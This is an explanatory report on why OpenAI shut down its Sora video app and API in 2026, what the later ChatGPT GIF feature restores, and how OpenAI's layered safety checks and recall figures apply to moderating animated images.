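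OpenAI first released the Sora app by invitation to iPhone users in the United States and Canada. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), reported that someone could ask for Homer Simpson doing Riverdance and get a 10-second video a few minutes later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let people use his likeness through Cameo, the feature for putting real people into clips, and users made absurd and sometimes violent videos with it.

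The clips went into a feed, and AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. O'Brien (2025) reported the day after the launch, in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, that OpenAI knew such feeds had a bad reputation. Altman said OpenAI would close the app if it didn't improve its users' lives, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*. Jin and Toonkel found that some employees thought a social app built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's brand, while others worried about the safety of letting people make such videos at all.

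The app still reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week of its launch. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports more than a million downloads in less than five days. ChatGPT took longer to reach a million, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI had suggested that Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", referring to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

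Most Sora users watched videos without making any. About a month after the launch, Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI's Sora is Evolving Like TikTok* that Altman had told staff 20 to 30 per cent of users made videos. That may be a good share for a social network, where many people never post, but the Sora team had said it was building an app for creativity over passive viewing. Having more viewers than creators kept costs down, since showing an existing clip takes far less compute than generating a new one.

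The app soon began to lose users. Jin and Toonkel cite estimates from Similarweb, a web and app analytics company, that Sora had about a million users worldwide at its peak, soon after the launch, and fewer than 500,000 some months later. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reported that downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January.

The fall in users is better evidence than the fall in downloads that people tried Sora and left, since downloads could also have fallen because most interested people already had the app. This is especially true because OpenAI was making the app available to more people at the time. Gray (2026) reports in *Sora UK 2026* that the app reached Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam in October and November, and that an Android version came out in all seven countries. Sora's potential audience was much larger by the end of November than in its first weeks, but its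 number of users never returned to its peak.

### The closing dates

On Monday 23 March 2026, OpenAI published a 750-word guide called "Creating with Sora safely". The next day it announced that Sora was closing. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* took the timing as a sign that OpenAI had decided in a hurry. But Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI was already looking for ways to pull back from Sora, so the timing could also mean that very few people at the company knew about the plan to close it.

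A post on X, reproduced in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), said goodbye to "the Sora app" and promised timelines for the app and the API. A spokesperson confirmed to reporters that OpenAI was ending both. The company also said it wouldn't support video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

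The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the API closed on 24 September. In late June, Microsoft removed Sora from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told users how to export their videos and warned that it would eventually delete whatever remained. Users could spend leftover Sora credits in Codex.

### The Disney agreement

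The closure also ended an agreement that OpenAI and Disney had announced in December 2025. It would have let people make Sora videos with more than 200 Disney characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. DeepLearning.AI's *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described it as exclusive and lasting three years. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, stream a selection of the videos on Disney+, and become a major customer, providing ChatGPT to its employees. OpenAI offered Disney stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licence fee for the characters, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

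Both companies sounded enthusiastic. Altman told CNBC that users' demand for Disney characters was "sort of off the charts", according to a column carried by ArcaMax. In February Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI had also begun testing a business version of Sora, which Disney hoped to use from the spring for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects.

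Accounts of how Disney heard the news differ. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that teams from the two companies met on Monday evening to work on a Sora project, and that Disney's team learned of the closure 30 minutes after the meeting. The same person called the decision "a big rug-pull" in the report, which BusinessWorld carried as *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. Jin and Toonkel write that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the public announcement. But Altman said in April that he had warned Iger and his successor, Josh D'Amaro, beforehand. These accounts can all be true if Altman told the two chief executives and they told few others.

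The companies never completed the agreement. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, so Disney lost a plan and some months of work, while OpenAI missed out on the investment. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* quotes Traube, a lawyer who saw earlier signs of trouble, including Disney's absence from OpenAI's latest funding round. He also suggested, without claiming to know, that OpenAI may have deliberately delayed the investment paperwork once it expected to close Sora.

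It is less clear how much of the wider relationship survived. At the end of March, Jin and Toonkel called it effectively dormant. A few days later, Altman said the companies were still discussing how to work together, and a source told TheWrap that they were re-evaluating Disney's plans to buy OpenAI's services. The original agreement had also covered pictures made in ChatGPT, which the closure didn't affect, so the companies could have kept that part.

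Disney has since found other partners for much of what it wanted from Sora. In August it turned to TikTok for fan-made shorts featuring its characters to show on Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November it announced plans to work with Adobe on generative AI models tailored to its films and characters (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*).

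### The shortage of processors

OpenAI has repeatedly explained the closure as a decision about how to use its compute. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* quotes a statement that the company was making daily trade-offs over compute and favouring "the highest-value uses". MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) repeats a report in The Information that Altman told employees ending Sora would free resources for the next generation of AI models. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) quotes Altman's April interview with the journalist Laurie Segall, his first since the closure, in which he said, "It’s all about compute."

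Jin and Toonkel report that in March OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed processors to run the coding and business products it planned to build on it. Researchers could see each team's share of the chips on an internal dashboard. Some were surprised by how many the Sora team had, because video earned little and did nothing to improve the language models.

Sora needed compute for research as well as for its users. The team was about to start training a new video model for ChatGPT when OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled it. OpenAI avoided that large future expense and also stopped paying to generate clips when it closed the app, though people outside the company could see only the saving from the closure.

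A shortage of processing power can't be the whole explanation, though. Axios noted that all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later pointed out that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had carried on with video anyway. OpenAI had less to gain from video than Google, which owns YouTube and can use video tools there. A full explanation also has to cover why OpenAI valued video less than other uses for the same chips.

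### What Sora cost

The best-known figure for Sora's losses, a million dollars a day, comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Jin and Toonkel, and many other outlets have repeated it. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a much higher figure that was already in circulation, a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. It also quotes an executive who called the cost "currently completely unsustainable".

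The two figures, one for losses and the other for spending, could both be right about the same period only if Sora earned $14 million a day, and nobody has suggested that it earned close to that much.

OpenAI's price for developers gives a rough way to check these figures. At $1 for a ten-second video, $1 million a day pays for a million videos. If Sora had 500,000 users a day, that comes to two videos each. The user count is from Similarweb and seems to be a daily figure, which is how Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day* took it. If only a quarter of users made videos, each of them made eight a day, which is a lot but believable for keen users. Some of the loss presumably went on staff and other expenses, which would lower these numbers.

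The Forbes estimate is harder to believe. At the price OpenAI charged developers, $15 million a day would pay for 15 clips a day for each of a million users, or 60 for each person who made any. Either a clip cost OpenAI several times that price, or the estimate was too high. The lower estimate fits the number of users better, but we can't be sure without knowing what a clip cost OpenAI.

Even so, a million dollars a day is about $365 million a year. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) put OpenAI's latest funding round at more than $120 billion, about 0.3 per cent of which would have covered Sora's losses for a year. Disney's $1 billion was also small by comparison. OpenAI could afford Sora, at least for a while, but it couldn't simply buy more processors at short notice.

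Sora might eventually have covered its costs through advertising, which can make short-video apps a great deal of money. But those apps need a large audience that returns every day, and Sora's was small and shrinking. Sora had also lost its technical lead. Industry sources told Field that it had been lagging behind competing video models, so OpenAI would have needed to spend more on research just to catch up.

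### Coding tools and business customers

While the Sora app was losing users, OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become popular with software engineers, and OpenAI rushed out a new version of Codex in response. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained customers in coding and business. The report came out a month after the Sora announcement, but it helps explain the pressure on OpenAI. A programmer who pays for Codex every month brings in money from the start, while the Sora app would have needed years to build an advertising business.

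OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to cut products that lost money. At a meeting on 24 March, it told employees about the closure and said that Altman would hand his oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres. That day OpenAI also scaled back its plans for shopping in ChatGPT, so that people could browse products there but OpenAI would no longer handle the purchases. Axios called Sora's closure the biggest sign so far that the company was moving from showy consumer products toward business. The shopping decision supports that reading, because shopping needs far less compute than video and OpenAI retreated from it anyway.

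Altman compared the decision to one OpenAI made when GPT-3 began to look important. He told Segall that the company had stopped other projects that were working well, including robotics, to concentrate its researchers and compute on the language model. He said that three or six months earlier, he hadn't expected to be in that position again. This time the priority was a generation of models that could power AI agents and automated researchers. The Sora team moved to research on simulating the physical world, with robotics as the goal.

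Competition for researchers helps explain Sora's growth more than its closure. In spring 2025 Meta tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's top researchers, including Bill Peebles, who led Sora. OpenAI gave him a raise to keep him, according to Jin and Toonkel, and he soon took charge of training a new video model and building the app. OpenAI may have given Sora so many chips partly to keep its staff happy, though Jin and Toonkel don't claim this. The closure didn't help OpenAI keep its video specialists. By September the app's former head was starting a company with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

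### Copyright and likenesses

OpenAI launched the app with fairly loose copyright rules, and users filled the feed with videos of characters they didn't own, such as Ronald McDonald. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, objected, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston. Users also made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. saying he dreamed of a new season of the video game *Fortnite*. After King's estate complained, OpenAI stopped people from using his likeness.

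OpenAI then gave copyright owners more control. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just killed its Sora AI video creation app* argued that the tighter restrictions "basically nuked the app". This is plausible, since much of the early fun came from putting famous characters in silly situations. But it is hard to test, because the novelty of AI video was wearing off in the same months and some users would probably have left anyway.

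The Disney agreement is evidence that copyright wasn't the main reason for the closure. It would have given users more than 200 famous characters with their owner's permission, and OpenAI cancelled it before finding out whether the characters would bring people back. OpenAI's statements to CBS News and Axios don't mention copyright or likenesses, though a company in legal difficulty might well keep quiet about it. The disputes had also been worst in the autumn, and by March OpenAI had changed its rules and found a major studio willing to license its work.

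The disputes could still have made Sora less attractive to keep. OpenAI had to check the videos, answer complaints and negotiate with studios, all for an app with few users.

### Altman, TikTok and addictive feeds

In July 2026, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast that he had studied TikTok while OpenAI was developing the Sora app. "I made myself get addicted to TikTok, because I wanted to just learn," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*). At first he used it for ten minutes before bed and thought he had it under control. Then he spent an hour on it one evening and about three hours on the couch with it one Saturday. He eventually deleted TikTok.

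The article's full headline added that OpenAI had killed Sora "for the same reason". In the remarks that outlets quoted, however, Altman was describing his own habit, and the article's summary says that OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much compute. *«Я получал от этого настоящее удовольствие, как от наркотика»* (Jin, 2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives compute as the reason.

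Altman had come closer to making the connection in April. Segall asked him about the earlier plan to put Sora into ChatGPT, and he said it would have created "a series of incentives" and that trying to win would have led OpenAI to make decisions it didn't want to make. Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the feature could encourage addictive use, as social media does. This is a reason to keep video out of ChatGPT. It would also apply to the Sora app, but OpenAI had launched the app knowing about the danger.

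Altman also said that OpenAI was discussing the ChatGPT plan "before the compute crunch came". This matches Jin and Toonkel's account, in which OpenAI first intended to keep selling video through ChatGPT and then dropped the idea along with everything else. The worry about addiction may have been sincere, but OpenAI seems to have kept the plan until it ran short of processors.

### Weighing the explanations

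In March, OpenAI gave up the Sora app, the API and the plan for video in ChatGPT. Explaining the app's closure alone isn't enough, because OpenAI could have closed a failing social network and kept selling video to developers and subscribers. The last three columns of the table give a judgement of how well each explanation accounts for each decision.

| Explanation | Who gives it | The app | The API | Video in ChatGPT |
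|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted the processors for other products | OpenAI and Altman, on the record; Jin and Toonkel | Well | Well | Well |
| People stopped using the app | Similarweb's estimates; reporters | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Video lost money | One unnamed person; a Forbes estimate | Well | Partly | Well |
| Copyright limits spoiled the app | 9to5Mac, as commentary | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
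| Video would push OpenAI toward addictive design | Altman, about ChatGPT | Partly | Poorly | Well |

The API shutdown is the hardest to explain, since developers paid for every second of video. OpenAI may have been charging them less than the videos cost to generate, or it may have decided that the same chips would earn more from Codex. It kept the API open for six months after the announcement. Developers needed time to move to other services, but the delay also suggests that the app and the cancelled training run accounted for most of the compute OpenAI wanted back quickly.

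These explanations mostly reinforce one another. The Fudan University commentary *After the Wave* (2026) also attributes the closure to a combination of costs, competition and changing priorities. If the app had attracted a hundred million users and a growing advertising business, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to keep allocating processors to it. And with chips to spare, OpenAI could have kept a small, unprofitable app running for another year while trying to find an audience for it.

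Altman's account and the Wall Street Journal's conflict over whether Sora was succeeding. Altman, comparing the decision with GPT-3, describes OpenAI as giving up good projects for a better one. Jin and Toonkel call Sora an expensive strategic miscalculation. Altman has an obvious interest in his version, and the user figures support the Journal's, at least for the app. In both accounts, OpenAI needed the compute elsewhere. It probably chose to cut Sora because the app used many processors for few people. MediaPost's *OpenAI, Disney* reports that Altman described the decision as a close one, so a busier app might have survived.

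## How much of what Sora offered has come back?

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026 and released GIFs in ChatGPT 225 days later, on 4 November, a gap of about seven and a half months.

The Sora app closed on 26 April, about six months before the GIF launch. The API lasted until 24 September, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* had reported it would, so developers went only 41 days without being able to buy moving images of any kind from OpenAI.

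People who used only ChatGPT had no such gap. OpenAI never put Sora's video into the chat, and users could already make crude animations there before November. Vlk told Czech readers in *ChatGPT vám nově vytvoří a upraví animovaný GIF* that the new part was a proper GIF they could edit frame by frame. The phrase "return to motion" fits only OpenAI's products as a whole.

### Sora and the GIF feature compared

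The table compares the GIF feature with Sora 2 as OpenAI launched it in September 2025.

| | Sora 2 | GIFs in ChatGPT | Has it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 10 seconds in the app at launch | In the API, 1.8 seconds by default and 16 frames at most; ChatGPT's own limit is unknown | In part |
| Sound | Speech and sound effects | None | No |
| Realism | Realistic, cinematic and anime styles | Good cartoons in reporters' tests; real people mostly unknown | Unknown |
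| Physical plausibility | Better than earlier models, with plenty of mistakes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Use of a person's likeness | Face and voice, from a verified recording | Face only, from an uploaded photo | In part |
| Social feed | Yes | None announced | No |
| Editing | Remixing a clip with a changed prompt | Changing single frames and playback speed | Yes, in another form |
| Developer access | Video API until 24 September 2026 | GIFs through the image API | For GIFs only |
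| Price to the user | Free at first, within limits | Included in the Free plan; daily limits unknown | Yes |

PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) described 10-second clips made from prompts or photos, and a ChatGPT user can begin a GIF either way. People can do quite different things with the results, partly because GIFs have no sound. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for Sora 2 had two ice-crusted explorers taking turns shouting in the snow. The clip of Martin Luther King Jr. dreaming of a new *Fortnite* season also depended on hearing him say it. A GIF would need a caption to convey either scene, and it would have to get to the joke within a couple of seconds.

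OpenAI emphasized Sora 2's handling of physics. Earlier video models tended to produce the requested result even when it made no sense, so a basketball player could miss a shot and the ball would jump into the hoop anyway. OpenAI said that in Sora 2 the ball would bounce off the backboard. It considered this important because a useful simulator has to get failures right as well as successes.

In a GIF of the same missed shot, the image model has to draw the ball at a believable height in each frame. No one seems to have tested how reliably it does this. Mistakes probably matter less in a GIF, because viewers forgive a cartoon ball that hangs in the air for a moment.

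### Likenesses, sharing and access

The Sora app's killer feature, according to Gizmodo, was the option to deepfake yourself and let other people deepfake you. Users made a short recording in the app to verify their identity and capture their face and voice, then chose who else could put them in a video. According to Axios, the app notified people when someone used their likeness. They could also see unfinished drafts that included them, remove any video they disliked and withdraw their permission altogether.

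You can upload a selfie and ask the GIF feature for an animation of yourself laughing or looking horrified. This brings back some of the fun of seeing yourself do something you never did, but without your voice. OpenAI doesn't appear to offer anything like Cameo's standing permission, which let a friend put you in a clip without asking for a photo each time.

The Sora team thought its social app was the best way to experience the model. The feed favoured people the user followed, and users could tell the recommendation system in ordinary language what they wanted to see. They could also remix a clip by changing the prompt or adding themselves. ChatGPT's GIF feature has no equivalent, so users have to share their GIFs in messages or on another company's network.

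The loss of Sora's social side may be smaller than it sounds. Gizmodo's writer, who was briefly caught up in the craze, said it never became a daily habit for the first wave of users. Axios reported that Sora also let people send videos to friends in a group message without posting them publicly. Of Sora's social uses, GIFs come closest to replacing this private sharing.

The GIF feature is arguably better than the Sora app for editing, because a ChatGPT user can repair one bad frame in a finished animation and keep the rest. Remixing a clip in the app meant generating a new one, which might lose the parts the user liked. The first Sora's storyboard gave people more control over particular frames, but they used it mainly to plan a clip.

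The GIF feature is also easier to get than Sora was. OpenAI released the Sora app by invitation, giving priority to heavy users of the first Sora and to Pro subscribers, and putting free ChatGPT users last. GIFs were available on every ChatGPT plan from the start, so they have probably reached more people than the million or so who used Sora at its peak. OpenAI hasn't published a figure to confirm this. It reported a total of 4 billion images a week on the day GIFs launched, too early for the total to include many GIFs.

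### OpenAI's video work since March

OpenAI closed the video API without listing a replacement. Suppose a property website had used Sora to turn photos of a house into a ten-second tour. The image API can now produce a silent loop of up to 16 frames, which might be enough to show a flickering fireplace but not to tour a house. The website would have to buy its video tours from another company.

Sora's 2024 and 2025 launch announcements are still online. OpenAI has added the same sentence to both, saying that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. The sentence doesn't direct people to another video service or to the GIF feature.

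OpenAI has given no public sign of reviving its plan to put video in ChatGPT either.

Sora's research may have outlasted its products. OpenAI moved the Sora team to simulation and robotics, which is consistent with how it described the Sora 2 app at launch, as something people could enjoy on the way to robots and general-purpose simulation.

A robot that has to lift a full cup of coffee could try different grips in a simulation before touching the cup. The simulation is useful only if it correctly predicts which grips spill the coffee. This is much the same problem as the missed basketball shot, and OpenAI can work on it without running a social network or selling clips.

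It is hard to tell how far this research has got. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a new video model or world simulator since March, and the Sora team has lost its leader, Bill Peebles. In October, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI had restarted its robotics work in recent months. That fits the plan for the Sora team, but it doesn't show that the robotics work uses the team's models.

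The same report said OpenAI had hired a co-founder of Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, to run a new "creator products" division. The division could plausibly make video tools, but there is no public evidence yet that it will.

### Talks with Katzenberg's start-up

The Sora model itself might return through Peebles and Katzenberg's start-up, which planned to train its own video models and win over film-makers. 新浪网's *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司* (2026) dates the first news of the start-up to 9 September. The Information reported that the founders were already talking to potential investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The third founder is Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox who runs the investment firm WndrCo with Katzenberg.

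It isn't entirely clear what Katzenberg's start-up will do. In *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, Waxman (2026) reported on 25 September that he was launching an animation studio and had taken inspiration from the previous few months of generative AI. The start-up could make films, as a studio does, sell tools to filmmakers, as companies that train models usually do, or do both.

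In mid-October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with the start-up over Sora. The fullest account of the proposed terms is in 凤凰网, which wrongly dates Sora's closure to May but otherwise follows The Information's reporting. The start-up would get access to the Sora model, adapt it and sell software or other services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. Neither company had commented, and the size of the stake wasn't public.

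The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. If it got them, it could run Sora on processors it rented and retrain the model for film work. Otherwise, OpenAI would presumably have to run Sora for the start-up, which would tie up processors that OpenAI had closed Sora largely to free.

AI companies guard their weights closely because they can't reliably get back a copy once someone else has it. But Peebles already knows how OpenAI built and trained Sora, so 凤凰网 said it would be no surprise if OpenAI shared weights or other sensitive information with him.

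Both sides might want a deal. The start-up originally planned to train its own models, which takes a lot of money and time, and Sora would give it a starting point. OpenAI would get a stake in a new company in return for a model that no longer earns it anything. The start-up would still have a lot of work to do, since Sora was reportedly already behind its competitors in March.

The talks don't appear to have led to a deal by early December 2026. A later newsletter from The Information, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, still described the venture as a new AI film company that Katzenberg and Peebles were launching. The talks may still be going on, since companies often negotiate in private for months. If they fail, Sora will probably stay closed.

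A successful deal would revive only part of Sora. Film-makers might get a professional tool from a start-up partly owned by OpenAI. People who used the app to put their friends in silly videos would get nothing unless the start-up also built something for the public.

### Calling it a return

The best argument for calling the GIF feature a "return to moving images" is that users can again ask OpenAI to make a dog in a photo dance, then send the result to a friend. For a joke in a group chat, a short silent loop may do nearly as well as a Sora clip.

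OpenAI has also put the feature where it had meant to put video. VentureBeat noted in its report on the closure that OpenAI openly planned to build a "super app" combining ChatGPT, Codex and other products. GIFs work in both ChatGPT and Codex, so they fit that plan better than a separate social network did.

VentureBeat quoted the Disney announcement as saying that "Sora and ChatGPT Images" would start generating fan-inspired videos in early 2026. ChatGPT Images made still pictures then, so this was probably loose wording, but the companies were already marketing the two products together as ways for fans to play with the same characters.

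OpenAI's handling of Sora at the time is the best argument against the phrase. A company going back into video would be expected to keep its video model or train a better one. OpenAI shut its video API in September, and by October it was discussing a deal that would let another company develop and sell Sora. It launched GIFs about three weeks after the talks were reported. The deal might still leave OpenAI free to use Sora itself, but nobody has reported that it plans to.

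GIFs can also be explained more simply, without Sora, as an extension of the image tools that OpenAI kept improving throughout the year. Reviewing Images 2.6 for TechRadar, Barlow treated it as a small step in that series, "only a 0.1 upgrade" with two new features.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly connected GIFs with Sora. It introduced them under the heading "Animate your ideas with GIFs", in an announcement that otherwise covered faster image generation, more precise editing and new options for developers. The closest it came was the phrase about bringing motion to images, an ordinary way to describe animation.

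One reporter, Oberoi, compared the feature to the GIF collections he already used. Another, Vlk, warned in his headline that AI slop, meaning low-quality AI material, was coming to people's chats. Critics had said much the same about Sora's feed.

OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence about how it built the feature. It had little to gain from reminding customers of a product it had just shut down, even if former Sora researchers had worked on GIFs. A list of credits for Images 2.6, like the one that named Peebles in December 2025, would show whether any of the Sora team helped build the GIF feature.

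## How are harmful or deceptive GIFs caught and labelled?

A GIF can break OpenAI's rules even if every frame would be acceptable as a still picture. For example, one frame might show a mayor at a table with an envelope in front of her, another her hand resting near the envelope, and the last an empty table and her hand inside her jacket. In sequence, they show her pocketing what looks like a bribe.

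OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its system card for Images 2.6, which describes the release's risks and safeguards. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Images 2.6 Explained* (2026) quotes the card as listing "harmful meaning conveyed across frames" among the risks that GIFs have and still images don't.

Judging frames separately can also make a harmless GIF look worse than it is. *챗GPT 이미지 2.6, 프롬프트 한 줄로 GIF 생성…전 요금제 대상이지만 순차 배포* (송, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Wikitree, says a PCMag journalist used the new feature to make a GIF of a man walking headfirst into a door. The frame in which his face hits the door could look like an injury, but the whole loop is plainly slapstick.

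Video has the same problem on a larger scale, and it adds sound. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI ran prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, users' comments and written descriptions of the scenes through its safety models. The written descriptions are a good way to deal with movement, because a text filter can judge a sentence such as "A woman hides an envelope in her jacket" even if no single frame shows the action. A GIF has no soundtrack to check and at most 16 frames in the API, so a safety model could look at all of them at once.

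### Checking a video while it plays

Runway, an American company that makes AI video tools, has had to solve a harder version of the problem because it is preparing models that show users a video while generating it. Users see the first frames before Runway can check the finished clip.

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system Runway designed and tested to catch harmful video. Runway checks the prompt and any uploaded image before generation starts. While the video plays, it sends frames to a fast safety model and stops the stream if the model finds a problem. The review takes less than half a second on average, or up to 12 frames at cinema speed. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most of the worst material, but borderline requests sometimes got through, and the tester glimpsed nudity before the stream stopped.

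Runway then checks the full video again before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context. This last check is the closest to what a GIF needs. OpenAI can run a check like this before the user sees anything, since ChatGPT doesn't play a GIF until it is finished.

### OpenAI's checks, from prompt to finished GIF

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks on still images in the September version. Images 2.6 probably keeps most of them, since OpenAI built the September checks on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0.

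If someone uploads a photo of a neighbour and asks ChatGPT to show him being arrested, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. When it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses without sending the request to the image model.

If the request passes, a second model checks the words and the photo together. OpenAI calls this a safety reasoning model and has trained it to consider what the user is trying to do. The photo of the neighbour is harmless on its own, and "show him being arrested" would be fine for a cartoon burglar, so the model needs both to recognize a possible attempt to smear a real person.

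The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches unacceptable images that result from innocent requests, as well as bad requests that the earlier checks missed.

OpenAI also applies a policy on biological weapons risks to every input and output image. To test the September models, it had them write their working and answers to biology questions inside images, then graded the answers. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but the company kept the extra check as a precaution.

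Trade coverage of the Images 2.6 system card describes two added checks for GIFs, one for sexualized motion and one for meaning that emerges across frames. A check designed for single pictures can miss both. A person standing with a hand on one hip is unremarkable in a still image, but the same pose can be part of a sexual dance in a GIF. The safety model has to examine the frames as a sequence to tell the difference. It also has to recheck the whole GIF after a user changes one frame, since the new frame can alter what the others mean.

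### Child sexual abuse material

OpenAI has separate measures for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It already had safeguards for minors when GPT-4o began making pictures in ChatGPT, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that release drew on lessons from DALL-E and Sora.

Companies detect images of child abuse in two main ways, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends tools for both. Hash matching turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It works well when someone uploads an old image again, but a picture an AI model has just made won't match any known fingerprint. To find new images, companies use classifiers, which are models that estimate whether an image shows abuse.

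On 16 November 2026, twelve days after the GIF launch, OpenAI released its own classifier for other organizations to use. It announced the classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, alongside guidance for developers and support for police investigators. The classifier works on images, so it would presumably check a GIF's frames and leave its movement to the other checks.

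OpenAI (2026) published a detailed evaluation with the classifier, covering tests on a prepared dataset, performance across demographic groups, results in live use and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this rare in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Until now, they write, platforms looking for new abuse images have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers, and the makers disclosed little about how well these work. A platform that knows how often a classifier errs can decide how many staff it needs to review the results.

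OpenAI reports any such material it finds, including in uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports, and immediately bans the account. It does this even when a request produces no picture.

### What 77.7 per cent recall means

According to the trade coverage, OpenAI's GIF moderation caught 77.7 per cent of rule-breaking GIFs in the company's evaluation and missed the other 22.3 per cent. The share caught is called recall.

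OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 defines recall more precisely. OpenAI had a grading model judge each image ten times and used the consensus to decide which images broke its rules. Recall was the share of those images caught by the prompt check, the image check, or both. If the image check catches 70 out of 100 violating images, and the prompt check catches 8 of the remaining 30, recall is 78 per cent. If OpenAI used the same method for GIFs, violations that the grader overlooked would be left out of the total and wouldn't lower recall.

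OpenAI's September results for still images give some idea of whether 77.7 per cent is low. OpenAI tried to make its models produce forbidden pictures and counted how often the result was safe, how often the checks blocked it and how often an unsafe picture got through. The last column of the table is calculated from those results as the number blocked divided by the number blocked or shown. The figures are for Sunburst, the more detailed of the two models.

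| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
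| Everything else, including faked pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

The 77.0 per cent in the bottom row is the share of hostile prompts that led to a harmless picture, so it isn't comparable with the 77.7 per cent for GIFs. The comparable figure for stills is the 95 per cent in the last column, or 93 per cent for Flare, the faster model. The checks therefore missed violating GIFs at roughly three to five times the rate they missed violating stills.

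The true gap could be smaller. The calculation assumes that every blocked request would have produced a forbidden picture, and some probably wouldn't have, so it may overstate how well the checks on stills work. The GIF test may also have used harder prompts. Still, we would expect a gap this large if the sequence of frames gives the checks an extra way to fail.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. For stills, the checks caught nearly all the sexual material but only 78 per cent of the pictures in the category for other wrongdoing. The perfect score for extremism is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary and that its automatic labels may contain errors. The overall GIF figure could combine strong results on sexualized motion with weak ones on deceptive sequences,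 or the reverse, and each problem would need a different fix.

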